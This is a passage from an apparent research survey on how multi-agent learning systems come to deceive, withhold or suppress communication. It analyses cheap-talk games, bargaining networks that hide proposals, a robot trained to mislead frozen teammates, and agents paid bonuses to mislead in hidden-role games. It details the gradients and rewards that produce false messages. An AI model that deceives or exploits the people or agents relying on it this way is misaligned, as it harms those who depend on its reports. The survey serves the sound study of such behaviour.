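When the sender sends the message for 0.1 in state 0, the receiver assigns a higher probability to a false state. The sender benefits and the receiver does worse, so the message is deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

By Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test, whether this exaggeration is misleading depends on how often the sender does it. If the sender uses the message for state 0.1 in a tenth of the cases of state 0, the receiver's probability for the true state rises from 5% to 9%, but its probability for state 0.1 rises to 91%. The logarithmic rule scores the receiver as better informed and the Brier rule as worse informed. Once the sender exaggerates in more than about 45% of cases, the Brier rule also scores the receiver as better informed. Rare exaggeration is therefore misleading, at least by the Brier rule, but habitual exaggeration is not. Neither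 rule accounts for the distance between states. In state 0, the receiver chooses an act between 0.05 and 0.1, which is much closer to the truth than the 0.5 it would choose without a message.

The sender loses in other states what it gains by exaggerating in one. As in equilibrium, its loss equals the receiver's loss plus b² at every moment of the cycle, so it does better than in the best equilibrium only because its messages are more informative. The sender keeps exaggerating because each step of the cycle benefits it briefly, until the receiver adjusts and removes the gain.

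This conclusion depends on the receiver keeping track of what the sender's messages have come to mean. If a host took each price suggestion at face value, exaggeration would push the host's prices up for as long as the algorithm kept exaggerating. Calvano and colleagues simulated versions in which some receivers read messages literally, or the sender lost a little reward for departing from the literal meaning. The same learning patterns appeared, and the sender tended to adopt the literal vocabulary. They do not report how much the literal receivers lost, although one would expect to find lasting deception among those receivers.

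### Why one code settles and the other does not

The two studies differ in three ways that could explain their results.

Condorelli and Furlan's sender stops trying spare messages as the temperature falls, so it no longer learns whether they have become attractive. Lasting exploration alone does not cause cycling, however, since Calvano and colleagues' sender converged when interests were shared.

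A receiver that learns from rewards keeps its old response to a message it no longer gets. Condorelli and Furlan found that their receivers' responses to redundant messages give the sender no reason to use them. By contrast, an optimal receiver answers every redundant message with 0.5, which gives senders whose state is near the middle a reason to use one.

Proofs of instability assume that a small change in the code produces a small change in the receiver's response. A receiver with 11 acts often keeps the same act after such a change. In the babbling example above, it would have stayed at 0.5 instead of moving to 0.518, and the sender would have learned nothing. This probably explains why some of Condorelli and Furlan's settled codes use several synonyms for the same group of states. Calvano and colleagues prove that such codes are unstable in their own setup.

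Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Condorelli and Furlan raised the number of acts to 21 and saw no substantial change, but the acts were still 0.05 apart. The most useful missing experiment would be to rerun their two learners with continued exploration.

It is also unclear what happens if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender, which seems more likely when people deal with an algorithm that updates constantly. Calvano and colleagues expect less informative outcomes, because the sender would be exaggerating to a receiver that still responds to an older code. The cycles might then grow or collapse into babbling. A patient receiver that tried to teach the algorithm might do better, and they conjecture that it could eventually impose the code it prefers. Neither idea has been tested, and they have yet to carry out their plan to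 study how people cope with a code that keeps changing.

### How the predictions fare

**Information transfer falls with the conflict of interest and vanishes past a threshold.** Condorelli and Furlan's learners fit this prediction well. Information fell as the bias rose, and it stayed above zero up to 0.3, the threshold below which equilibrium theory allows communication with six states. The main departure was at small biases, where the learners conveyed less information than they could have. The prediction is less secure with lasting exploration and an optimal receiver. In that setting, messages carried more information than the best equilibrium allows at b = 0.1 and 0.2, and Calvano and colleagues' proof of instability also covers babbling at any larger bias. Their sender therefore shouldn't settle into babbling even where it is the only equilibrium. The proof doesn't show how much information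 the messages would carry there, and the simulations stop at 0.2.

**Receivers that can adapt discount misleading signals.** In Condorelli and Furlan's main simulations, both agents learned at the same rate and the sender gained no lasting advantage. The one apparent exception is the unexplained variant with more low states. Calvano and colleagues can't test this prediction because they assume a receiver that discounts perfectly or learns faster than the sender.

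**Play may cycle without settling, and signals can then carry information.** In Calvano and colleagues' game of partial conflict, the sender's play cycles and its signals inform the receiver. This cycle is more useful to the receiver than those theorists found in zero-sum games, including Wagner's chaotic one, because the two sides still agree on roughly where the act should be. Condorelli and Furlan's learners did not cycle. An experimenter who records only rewards could miss a cycle, as Garrido-Merchán shows with rock–paper–scissors, where a population under the replicator dynamics keeps shifting between the three moves while its average payoff stays at exactly zero.

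## Neural networks in sender–receiver and bargaining games

Condorelli and Furlan's learners kept a separate estimate for every pairing of state and message, which is practical only in small games. A neural network instead computes each choice from its input, so it can respond to states that were not in its training. Similar states also tend to produce similar signals, whether or not this benefits the sender. In one of the first experiments to give such networks separate rewards and a cheap-talk channel, the networks played a bargaining game and made almost no use of the channel.

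### Bargaining with and without visible proposals

Cao and colleagues had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately valued each type of item at between 0 and 10 per unit. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The turn limit varied randomly from 4 to 10, because a fixed limit would let one agent wait until the end and then make a lopsided offer. The agents' interests partly conflict, since both want a deal and can gain by trading items they value differently, but each wants more of whatever it values.

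Depending on the condition, the agents had a channel that showed them each other's proposals, a cheap-talk channel for short strings of symbols with no preset meaning, both, or neither. An accepted proposal took effect in every condition, so agents without the proposal channel accepted divisions they could not see.

Selfish agents that could see proposals learned to compromise, and each ended up with more than half of the reward it would have earned by taking the whole pool. With both the proposal and cheap-talk channels open, selfish agents reached 87% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% with no channel and 75% with cheap talk alone. With cheap talk alone, one agent took all the items, and which agent did so kept changing during training.

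The selfish agents' messages mostly repeated a single symbol, regardless of the items. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the agents' private values from the messages. It got the first agent's values right 21% of the time and the second agent's 25%, compared with 20% when it saw no messages. When both agents earned the sum of the two rewards, cheap talk raised the joint reward from 95% of the maximum with no channel to 99%, and the classifier recovered the second agent's values 81% of the time. The second agent reported its values, and the first used them to work out the division.

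Cao and colleagues offer two explanations for the selfish agents' failure. The first is Crawford and Sobel's theory, which they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That overstates the theory, which allows coarse communication up to a threshold of divergence, and nobody had measured how far interests diverge in the bargaining game. The second is that each game was a single encounter between agents with no memory, so an agent could not punish a partner whose messages did not match its proposals.

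They also trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some cooperative, meaning rewarded for the joint outcome. With cheap talk as the only channel, a selfish agent learned to collect at least 97% of its possible reward from the cooperative members, but the messages contributed little to this result. A code developed in only one setting, in which the agent facing the community was cooperative.

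### A game with an adjustable conflict

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Michael Noukhovitch, Travis LaCroix and colleagues designed a game in which they could set the degree of conflict between sender and receiver. The sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round. The sender sees its target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 64 to 256. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

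At b = 0 the targets coincide. At b = 180° they lie opposite each other, so the two losses always add up to 180°. If the symbols carry no information, each agent loses 90° on average. Any point between the two targets achieves the lowest possible sum of losses, b. The point halfway between them gives each agent a loss of b/2, so for any b below 180° a suitable code could leave both agents better off than uninformative symbols would.

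Both networks kept learning throughout. The sender learned by policy gradient, from the losses that followed the symbols it sent. The receiver's task was easier because its loss is a known function of the point it picks, so it could calculate exactly how to improve. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven values of the bias b from 0° to 180°. For each value, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and network size, and reported the one with the lowest summed loss, averaged over five runs. The results therefore show what training can achieve at each bias, which may be better than what it usually achieves.

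At low biases, the agents did better with communication than without it. The lowest summed loss rose with the bias b, and at 120° information transfer became "chaotic and negligible". At 180°, after some early instability, the symbols carried no information. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation.

The summed loss is an imperfect measure of this because it can never be lower than b, so it would rise with b even if the receiver always knew the exact target. The failure at b = 120° is better evidence. The sum could have been as low as 120°, but even the best of 100 combinations barely improved on the 180° expected from guessing.

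### Codes without an equilibrium

Noukhovitch and colleagues see their result as confirming Crawford and Sobel's threshold, but that threshold was derived for a line, and their game uses a circle. On a line, each interval in an equilibrium code must be 4b longer than its neighbor on one side. On a circle, the same condition would require the first interval to be longer than itself, which is impossible. If the receiver gives each symbol a single answer, as it did here, no useful code is a Nash equilibrium at any b above zero. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect a threshold at 120°.

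The networks communicated anyway, without settling on fixed policies. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that their agents generally never converged to one policy, although their losses stayed low. In a game set on a line, Calvano and colleagues also found that the sender's messages kept changing but still informed the receiver.

The circle may make such movement easier. Suppose b is 30° and the sender uses symbol X for a target of 100°, so the receiver answers X with 130°. A sender whose target is 130° then does best by sending X. If senders at every target shift their symbols this way, the receiver learns that X now indicates 130° and answers with 160°, and the shift begins again. On a line, exaggerated messages pile up at the end of the scale and lose information, but on a circle the whole code could rotate indefinitely and stay informative. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not track individual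 symbols, so nobody knows whether this happened.

### Senders that reveal too much

In a second version of the game, the sender sent a number instead of a symbol. For each target, its network produced the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the message was a random draw from it. Summed losses were lower than with symbols, which by the usual measure means better communication.

At biases of 120° and 150°, however, the best runs left the receiver with almost no loss and the sender with a loss close to b, more than the 90° it would have lost without communication. Across the 100 combinations of settings, the sender's loss was typically about b higher than the receiver's, and at the two highest biases tested, very few senders did better than they would have without communication. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation by the receiver, which exploits the sender.

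The sender could always limit its loss by sending the same number for every target, because the receiver's answer would then be 90° away from the target on average, whatever that answer was. A sender that loses 150° has therefore failed to learn this simple strategy.

Several features of the setup make this failure likely. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so nearby targets produce nearby messages, and the message reveals the target unless the sender learns to hide it. The receiver can follow each change in the sender's code using exact gradients, while the sender learns from noisy samples. The sender can hide its target by adding noise, but it has trouble learning to control that noise. If v is the variance and the message is z standard deviations from the mean, the policy gradient multiplies the sender's advantage by the first expression below when the network outputs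 v, and by the second when it outputs log v.

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(m)}{\partial v} = \frac{z^2-1}{2v} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(m)}{\partial \ln v} = \frac{z^2-1}{2}$$

In the first case, compared with a variance of 1, the updates are 100 times larger at a variance of 0.01 and 100 times smaller at a variance of 100, so a sender with little noise makes erratic changes and one with a lot of noise hardly learns. In the second case, the size of the updates doesn't depend on the variance.

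When Noukhovitch and colleagues switched to the logarithm, far fewer senders were exploited. The agents shared the losses fairly evenly even at 120°, and overall performance was much better at 120° and 150°. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the earlier results to optimization difficulties but did not isolate the cause. The exploitation therefore came from this particular training setup, not from continuous messages as such.

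Switching to continuous messages also moved the threshold, as agents still conveyed information at 120° and 150°, where symbols had failed. The Crawford–Sobel bound, which Garrido-Merchán describes as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", holds for agents in equilibrium. These agents weren't in equilibrium, and the architecture made a large difference.

Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum of squared losses, because the plain sum doesn't reflect how the loss is divided between the agents. At b = 120°, the plain sum is 120 both when the sender is exploited (losing 120° while the receiver loses 0°) and when each agent loses 60°. The sum of squares is 14,400 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. The squared measure still selected exploitative runs in the first continuous version, so they advise checking that both agents gain.

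### An agent that hides its proposals

Noukhovitch and colleagues also repeated Cao and colleagues' bargaining experiment. As in the original, agents that could see each other's proposals divided the items fairly evenly, and with no channel, one agent took nearly everything. That agent was the second mover in the original runs but the first mover in the new ones. Adding the cheap-talk channel did not change this result, whereas Cao and colleagues' agents had taken turns winning. The original code was not public, and Noukhovitch and colleagues could not explain the difference after several weeks of work with help from the original team.

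To test whether the agents had found it too hard to invent a code, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the strings of symbols with a mask. For each of the three items, an agent chose whether to show or hide the number in its proposal. An agent could now communicate perfectly by learning to always show all three numbers.

The rewards stayed the same. The losing agent showed much of its proposal, and the winning agent hid everything. Hiding made sense for the winner, whose share dropped to about half whenever proposals were visible. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that the winner had learned to suppress communication, which explains the original failure better than an inability to communicate does.

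The winner's messages were not false, and because it hid everything in every game, its partner could infer nothing from the silence. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, the winner withheld information from its partner without deceiving it. Ward and colleagues' broader definition would count this as deception, since the partner accepted proposals that it would probably have refused if it had seen them.

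Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the game so that an agent ended it by repeating its opponent's last proposal instead of accepting it. There are 216 possible proposals, so an agent that can't see its opponent's is unlikely to match it, and without communication both agents now did badly. With the cheap-talk channel, both earned more on average, although their rewards fluctuated and they still missed much of the possible reward.

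This result shows that selfish networks can communicate without repeated encounters. It doesn't show that they could have communicated in the original game, because the new rule adds a strong common interest in matching proposals. The rule also removes much of the reason to lie, because an agent that misreports its proposal makes a match less likely, and neither agent earns anything without a match.

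### Anticipating the other agent's learning

An earlier version of the circular-game study reported that learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) made training more stable and reduced losses, especially when the conflict was strong. The published version uses only standard learning methods.

An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner calculates what its loss will be after the other agent's next learning step. If the two agents' weights are θ¹ and θ² and the other agent's learning rate is η, agent 1 minimizes

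$$L^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big)$$

The second term inside the brackets depends on θ¹, so agent 1 accounts for how its behavior changes what the other agent learns. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA learners usually find tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates if the other does and defects otherwise.

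This could stabilize a code in a similar way. In the two-state game with partial conflict, lying benefits the sender only until the receiver adjusts, after which the sender gets less reward than it would by being truthful. An ordinary learner responds only to the immediate gain, while a LOLA sender also accounts for part of the later loss. However, LOLA looks only one step ahead, so if the receiver learns slowly, the sender will have little incentive to be truthful.

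*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this short horizon among LOLA's limitations, along with its noisy gradient estimates and its assumption that each agent knows how the other learns. LOLA can also leave both agents worse off. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives an example in which two agents choose numbers x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary learners that start from the same point settle on 0.5 each, with a loss of 0. LOLA learners with a learning rate of 0.1 settle on about 0.67 each, with a loss of about 0.44, because each raises its number expecting the other to lower its own. LOLA's benefit in the circular game therefore may not carry over to other signaling games.

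Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, approach the problem from the sender's side. They explain why networks with conflicting rewards so often end up ignoring each other's signals. Early in training, the sender's signals are mostly random, so the receiver learns to disregard them and the pair ends up babbling. Their remedy adds a term to the sender's gradient:

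$$\nabla_\eta V^{S} \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[W^{S}(s,a)\big(\nabla_\eta \log \pi(a \mid o,\sigma) + \nabla_\eta \log \varphi_\eta(\sigma \mid s,o)\big)\Big]$$

Here φ is the sender's policy, with weights η, and π is the receiver's. The signal is σ, the receiver's own observation is o, and W is the sender's expected reward after act a in state s. The last term is the ordinary policy gradient. The other term captures how a small change in the signal would change the receiver's act. Unlike the error signals in a fully cooperative channel, it trains the sender to increase its own reward. Lin and colleagues also constrain the sender to signals that the receiver gains by following. They report that the method works on several tasks with partly conflicting rewards.

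A sender with access to the internals of the receiver's policy has an advantage that most senders lack. Noukhovitch and colleagues avoided a training method that would have given the sender similar access because they considered it unfair to the receiver.

### A sender that commits to its honesty

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, varied the conflict between sender and receiver in a task with many steps. The receiver moved on a 10 × 10 grid with apples and diamonds, earning 1 for each apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender saw the whole grid and recommended moves. It earned cos θ for each apple and sin θ for each diamond that the receiver collected, so the two agents' rewards were identical at θ = 0° and opposite at θ = 180°.

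The receiver was a neural network that learned when to follow the advice. The much simpler sender could already calculate the best move for each agent, and learned only how often to recommend the move best for the receiver instead of the one best for itself. It chose this rate before each episode and had to keep to it. The receiver saw about 10% or 50% of the grid.

| Conflict θ | Receiver sees 10%: receiver's reward | Sender's reward | Receiver sees 50%: receiver's reward | Sender's reward |
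|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 43.1 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 18.2 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | 35.3 | −3.4 |
| 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | 31.8 | −74.8 |

Without a sender, the receiver earned −20.8 when it saw little and 11.7 when it saw more. (Both agents' rewards include a deduction of about 21 points per episode, judging by the number of objects collected.) The receiver always earned more with the sender's advice, but the gain became much smaller as the conflict grew. When the receiver saw little, the sender typically gave only self-serving advice, and the receiver followed it because it had no good alternative. The sender's advice had to be more useful when the receiver saw more.

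At 180° the two rewards add up to about −42 in both conditions, so the game is effectively zero-sum. The sender earned −35.4 and −74.8 in the two conditions, but would have earned roughly −21 and −55 if the receiver had acted alone. Giving advice lowered its reward, but the design did not let it stay silent. The robots that could not hide their position at the food had a similar problem.

Sreenivas and Larson report clearer lying in a smaller game without neural networks. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and earns 1 whenever a recruiter hires one. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, because recommending more would make hiring recommended students a loss on average. The professor often learned to recommend all strong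 students and 45% of the weak ones. Recommending a weak student lowered the probability that the student was weak from 67% to 47% and usually got the student hired, so it was deceptive by both Skyrms's and Fallis and Lewis's definitions. The professor averaged 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06.

These false letters work because the professor commits to a rate of lying that the recruiter can see. In cheap talk, where there is no such commitment, a professor with this reward would gain by recommending everyone, and the letters would become uninformative.

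### Message costs remain untested

None of these experiments tests the fourth prediction, that suitable signal costs stabilize partial honesty. Sreenivas and Larson let the sender charge the receiver a share of its reward for advice, but this fee does not penalize lying. It mostly benefited the sender. When the two had identical interests and the receiver saw little, the receiver's reward fell from 53.7 to 6.3.

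Other studies have some of the necessary features. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) gives each signal a fixed production cost, but its agents are an evolving population without neural networks. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, analyze a speaker that gives up a reward u whenever it signals, but the speaker and listener share all rewards. They show that costs can keep a code from emerging. If the listener must guess one of n equally likely facts, a pair that signals can displace a silent pair only if its guesses are right more often than u + 1/n. With four facts and u = 0.5, a perfect code earns 1 and silence earns 0.75, but a partly learned code that is right 70% of the time earns only 0.7.

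*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) leaves signal costs to future work and warns that they could eliminate useful signaling, because its senders gain little from their own signals. Garrido-Merchán suggests that a message in reinforcement learning could be costly if it used up limited bandwidth, took the place of a physical action, or caused a delay. A direct test could add one of these costs to the signals in a game like the begging game.

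### Less communication, but little lying

The first prediction holds in part. Information transfer with discrete symbols fell as the conflict grew and nearly vanished at 120°, much as it did for Condorelli and Furlan's learners. But the threshold depended on the type of message, and equilibrium theory doesn't predict a threshold in this game. It is safer to expect communication to become harder to learn as the conflict increases than to stop at a calculable bias.

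The available evidence also fits the second prediction, that adapting receivers discount misleading signals. Senders in the circular game did not gain a lasting advantage, and even with symbols the receivers usually did somewhat better. Lin and colleagues cite a similar observation from Jaques and colleagues, who gave agents extra reward for influencing each other and found that listeners paid attention only when it benefited them. However, adaptation did not protect the losing agent in the bargaining game. A receiver that learns to discount false signals still can't recover information the sender withholds, and refusing every hidden proposal would have earned the losing agent nothing.

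The networks provide clear examples of suppression and of exploitation of the sender, but no comparably clear example of lying. This is partly because the experimenters recorded rewards and losses but did not calculate how each message changed the receiver's probabilities, so they could have missed misleading signals in a code that kept shifting. The senders also had few opportunities to lie. Their rewards conflicted with the receivers' from the first round, when the signals were still random, so most receivers never came to trust a code that the sender could abuse.

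## Agents that share a world and a learned channel

Unlike the networks in the sender–receiver games, Blumenkamp and Prorok's robots first learned a code as a team, and then one of them began learning to maximize its own reward. The robots also moved in a shared world, so a false message could send a teammate elsewhere and leave more reward for the sender.

### The shared channel

Each robot sees nearby obstacles, its own position and the cells it has covered itself. It does not see which cells its teammates have covered, so it depends on messages for this and cannot check them. A network called the encoder turns what the robot sees into a vector of numbers, and the robot sends this vector to every robot within a fixed distance. A graph neural network, which works on points and the links between them, then combines the vectors:

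$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

Row i of X is the message from robot i. The matrix S records which robots are in range of each other. Its power Sᵏ carries messages over k links, so robots receive information from distant robots through the ones in between. Training sets the matrices Hₖ, which determine what the robots take from messages at each distance. A final network turns row i of X′ into the probabilities of robot i's possible moves.

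Because the channel adds up the vectors from different neighbors, a robot can't easily single out one sender and ignore it.

### Training through the partners' responses

In the main task, all six robots learned for 20 million time steps to maximize the sum of their rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then gave one robot its own weights, froze the other five, and trained that robot for 40 million steps to maximize its own reward. In the third phase, they resumed training the five and kept the sixth fixed.

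The second phase used this gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{6} \nabla_\theta \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\,\hat{A}\Big]$$

θ stands for the self-interested robot's weights and Â for its advantage. Each teammate's policy πʲ also depends on θ, because the messages a teammate receives affect its moves. An ordinary policy gradient would contain only the term for the robot's own action. The other five terms adjust its messages. For example, if a teammate turns left at a fork and the self-interested robot then finds more uncovered cells than expected on the right, the update changes the robot's message to make the teammate more likely to turn left in that situation.

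In the first phase, the team learned by the same formula, with the sum of all six advantages in place of Â. The same learning rule therefore produced both truthful and false messages when applied to different rewards.

The method requires access to the teammates' networks because it calculates how a small change in a message would change their behavior. Lin and colleagues later gave their senders a gradient with a similar requirement. A robot that learned only from the rewards following its messages would have to find useful lies by trial and error, and the experiment does not show how long that would take.

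### What the false messages were worth

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks. In the coverage task, the robots explore a 24 × 24 grid, with obstacles in 40% of the cells, and earn a reward of 1 for each cell that nobody has covered yet. In the split version, the robots are rewarded only for covering cells in the right half of the grid, and they start in the left half and have to pass through a single gap. In path planning, 16 robots move through a small warehouse, where two robots cannot occupy the same cell. Over 50 time steps, each robot earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal.

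| Task | Average reward of | All cooperate | Self-interested robot silenced | Self-interested robot sends messages | Team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Teammates | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested robot | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Teammates | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested robot | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Teammates | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
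| | Self-interested robot | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested robot's reward by 128%, 229% and 112% compared with a silenced robot. The silenced robot is a weak baseline because it earned less than its teammates in every task.

A robot in the fully cooperative team would be a more natural comparison, but the figures for that team seem too high. In the split task, six robots averaging 52.9 would have covered 317 cells, but the half that gives reward has at most 288. Dividing the six robots' total by five would explain this, because the total would then be 265 cells, the same as in the other three conditions. In that case, a cooperative robot earned about 56 in the first task, 44 in the second and, if the same correction applies, 27 in the third. The self-interested robot would then have earned 86%, 106% and 38% more.

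In the two coverage tasks, the false messages mostly transferred reward from the teammates to the self-interested robot. In the split task, the robot gained 63 cells by sending messages, and its five teammates together lost 64. In path planning, it gained 20 time steps at its goal, while its 15 teammates lost 19 each, or about 287 in all. The robot was not trained to harm anyone. Blumenkamp and Prorok write that such agents "are simply programmed to disregard other agents' rewards", so the robot learned to send messages that gave it a small gain even though the others lost 14 times as much.

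### Decoding the messages

To find out what the robots were sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, the interpreter, on 50,000 messages from cooperative robots to reconstruct a robot's observation from its message. It recovered the cells those robots had covered, or their goals in path planning. When they applied it to the self-interested robot's messages, the reconstructions were much less accurate and showed false coverage and false goals.

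This alone would not prove that the messages were misleading, because the interpreter produces some map for any vector it receives and would produce a false one even from a message that meant nothing to the teammates. Blumenkamp and Prorok addressed this with a second interpreter, which they trained to reconstruct, from the combined messages, each robot's picture of what the whole team has covered. When the self-interested robot was sending messages, its teammates' pictures were wrong. Since the sender benefited from these errors, its messages were deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's definition. They were also false in Skyrms and Barrett's sense, because the code got its meaning while the robots had a common interest.

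*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment that tested whether the team lost reward because of the false messages or because it had a self-interested member. The experiment used a smaller team, with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones. When the experimenters made the self-interested agent send correct messages, the team did about as well as when that agent sent none. Most of the damage therefore came from the false messages.

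### A team trained to trust

The deception disappeared when the robots had nothing to compete for. Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested robot alone in one half of a divided map and its teammates in the other, with the communication links intact. The robot learned to cover its half, its teammates' reward stayed level, and it made no difference whether the robot could send messages. Misleading messages brought it no reward, so it did not learn to send them.

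Where the robots did compete, the teammates were easy to deceive. In the first phase, every message they received came from a robot that gained when the team gained, so they had no reason to learn caution. Their weights then stayed fixed for 40 million steps while the self-interested robot learned how they responded. A teammate that drove to a supposedly uncovered cell and earned nothing, or avoided a cell that was still free, could not learn from the mistake. The experiment therefore does not show that lying would emerge if all the robots kept learning.

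The retrained team recovered most of its reward in all three tasks, and the self-interested robot earned less than when it was silenced. This may be because the robot had learned to move as if its teammates would stay out of its way. Or the team may have learned to use the robot's false messages to predict where it was going, which would make the robot an exploited sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not distinguish between these explanations.

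### Agents paid to mislead or hide

In other experiments, the designers reward agents directly for keeping others misinformed. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls this approach deceptive reinforcement learning and distinguishes it from deception that emerges without such an incentive.

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained agents on two tasks of this kind. In "physical deception", two agents know which of two landmarks is the target. They gain when either of them is near it and lose when an adversary, which does not know the target, gets close. The agents learned to cover both landmarks. They reached the target in 94.4% of episodes, while the adversary reached it in 39.2%. Despite the task's name, covering both landmarks hides the target without giving the adversary false information.

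In the second task, "covert communication", Alice has to tell Bob over a message channel which of two messages she received. Eve listens in, and Alice and Bob lose reward when Eve identifies the message. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve lacks. Lowe and colleagues compared two learning methods. In the stronger one, during training, each agent estimates its future reward from what all the agents observe and do. In the weaker one, each agent learns from its own observations and actions.

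| Alice and Bob's method | Eve's method | Bob correct | Eve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 92.7% | 67.6% |

Eve would be right half the time by guessing. With the stronger method on both sides, she got almost no information from Alice's messages. With the weaker method, she did worse than guessing, which suggests the messages sometimes misled her. Lowe and colleagues also report that rewards in this task can swing widely during training as the agents adapt to each other.

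Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, removed the message channel, so agents could mislead each other only by how they moved and when they shot. Their game, which resembles Werewolf, gives players secret roles. Four blue players know where a general is and try to rescue him. One red player tries to find and kill him, and one green player collects wood. Only the red player can see the others' roles.

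Aitchison and colleagues paid some red players a bonus for actions that would make others doubt their role. The bonus is −log ρ, where

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a player with the agent's true role takes action a after history h. The denominator is the probability that an observer who is unsure of the role assigns to that action. Suppose an observer gives a red player a 25% chance of being red. Red players take a certain step 10% of the time, and other players take it 30% of the time. The observer then expects the step with probability 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25, so ρ is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Taking the step lowers the observer's probability of red to 10% and earns the player a bonus of 0.92. The bonus is Skyrms's measure of information about the true state with the sign reversed, except that the agent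 has to estimate what the observer knows.

Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would score 0.659, and conclude that the deception left blue worse off than having no observations. This conclusion is uncertain because the margin of error on 0.617 is 0.08. Deception raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, so red still lost most of the time.

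Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, although its interests conflicted with blue's and blue players had to rely on teammates they could not identify. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception is either less useful to red than they expected or too hard to learn. The second explanation fits the contrast with Blumenkamp and Prorok's robot, which could calculate how its messages would affect teammates that had stopped learning, whereas red had to find a long sequence of misleading moves while blue was also learning. The neutral green player did become more deceptive without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red had started to imitate green, green had to avoid looking green to escape blue's hostility.

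Few studies of hidden-role games could have observed deceptive messages, because deep reinforcement learning work on these games usually doesn't let players communicate, as the theoretical paper *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) notes. In *RLupus* (2021), however, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi gave players of Werewolf a learned signal and found that it greatly increased one class of players' chances of winning.

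### Agents that learn to fall silent

An agent can also protect its information by not sending a message. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduces IC3Net, a system in which each agent's network has a gate that is either open or closed. When the gate is closed, the agent's vector does not reach the others. Each agent uses policy gradient to learn from its own reward when to open its gate.

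Singh and colleagues tested IC3Net on predators searching a grid for a prey that doesn't move. A predator loses 0.05 per time step until it reaches the prey. In the competitive version, it then receives 0.05 per step divided by the number of predators at the prey, so a second arrival halves the first one's reward. In the cooperative version, the reward rises with each arrival. Cooperative predators kept their communication gates open nearly all the time, while competing predators communicated rarely, and mostly before they reached the prey.

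In a further test, the prey was also a learner and could send messages. It earned 0.05 per step until a predator arrived, and it almost never communicated in any version of the task. Its silence isn't clear evidence of suppression, because the prey and the predators shared the same network weights and trained together. When competing predators learned to close their gates, the same update pushed the prey toward silence. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a third version, where one predator's arrival doesn't affect the others' rewards. The prey learned silence easily there, they write, because the predators' weights were also moving away from cooperation.

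The cooperative version is better evidence because the predators' learning pushed the shared weights toward communication. The prey also communicated at first and took longer to learn to stay silent, but it still did. Its own reward therefore seems to have been enough to produce silence, though the results can't show how quickly it would have learned this with its own weights.

Shared weights also make lying harder to learn, because the predators' error signals pass back through the continuous channel into a network that the prey also uses. The predators' learning therefore shaped the content of the prey's messages, and the gate was the main part the prey could use to its own advantage. The absence of false messages from the prey is thus little evidence of how an opponent with separate weights would behave.

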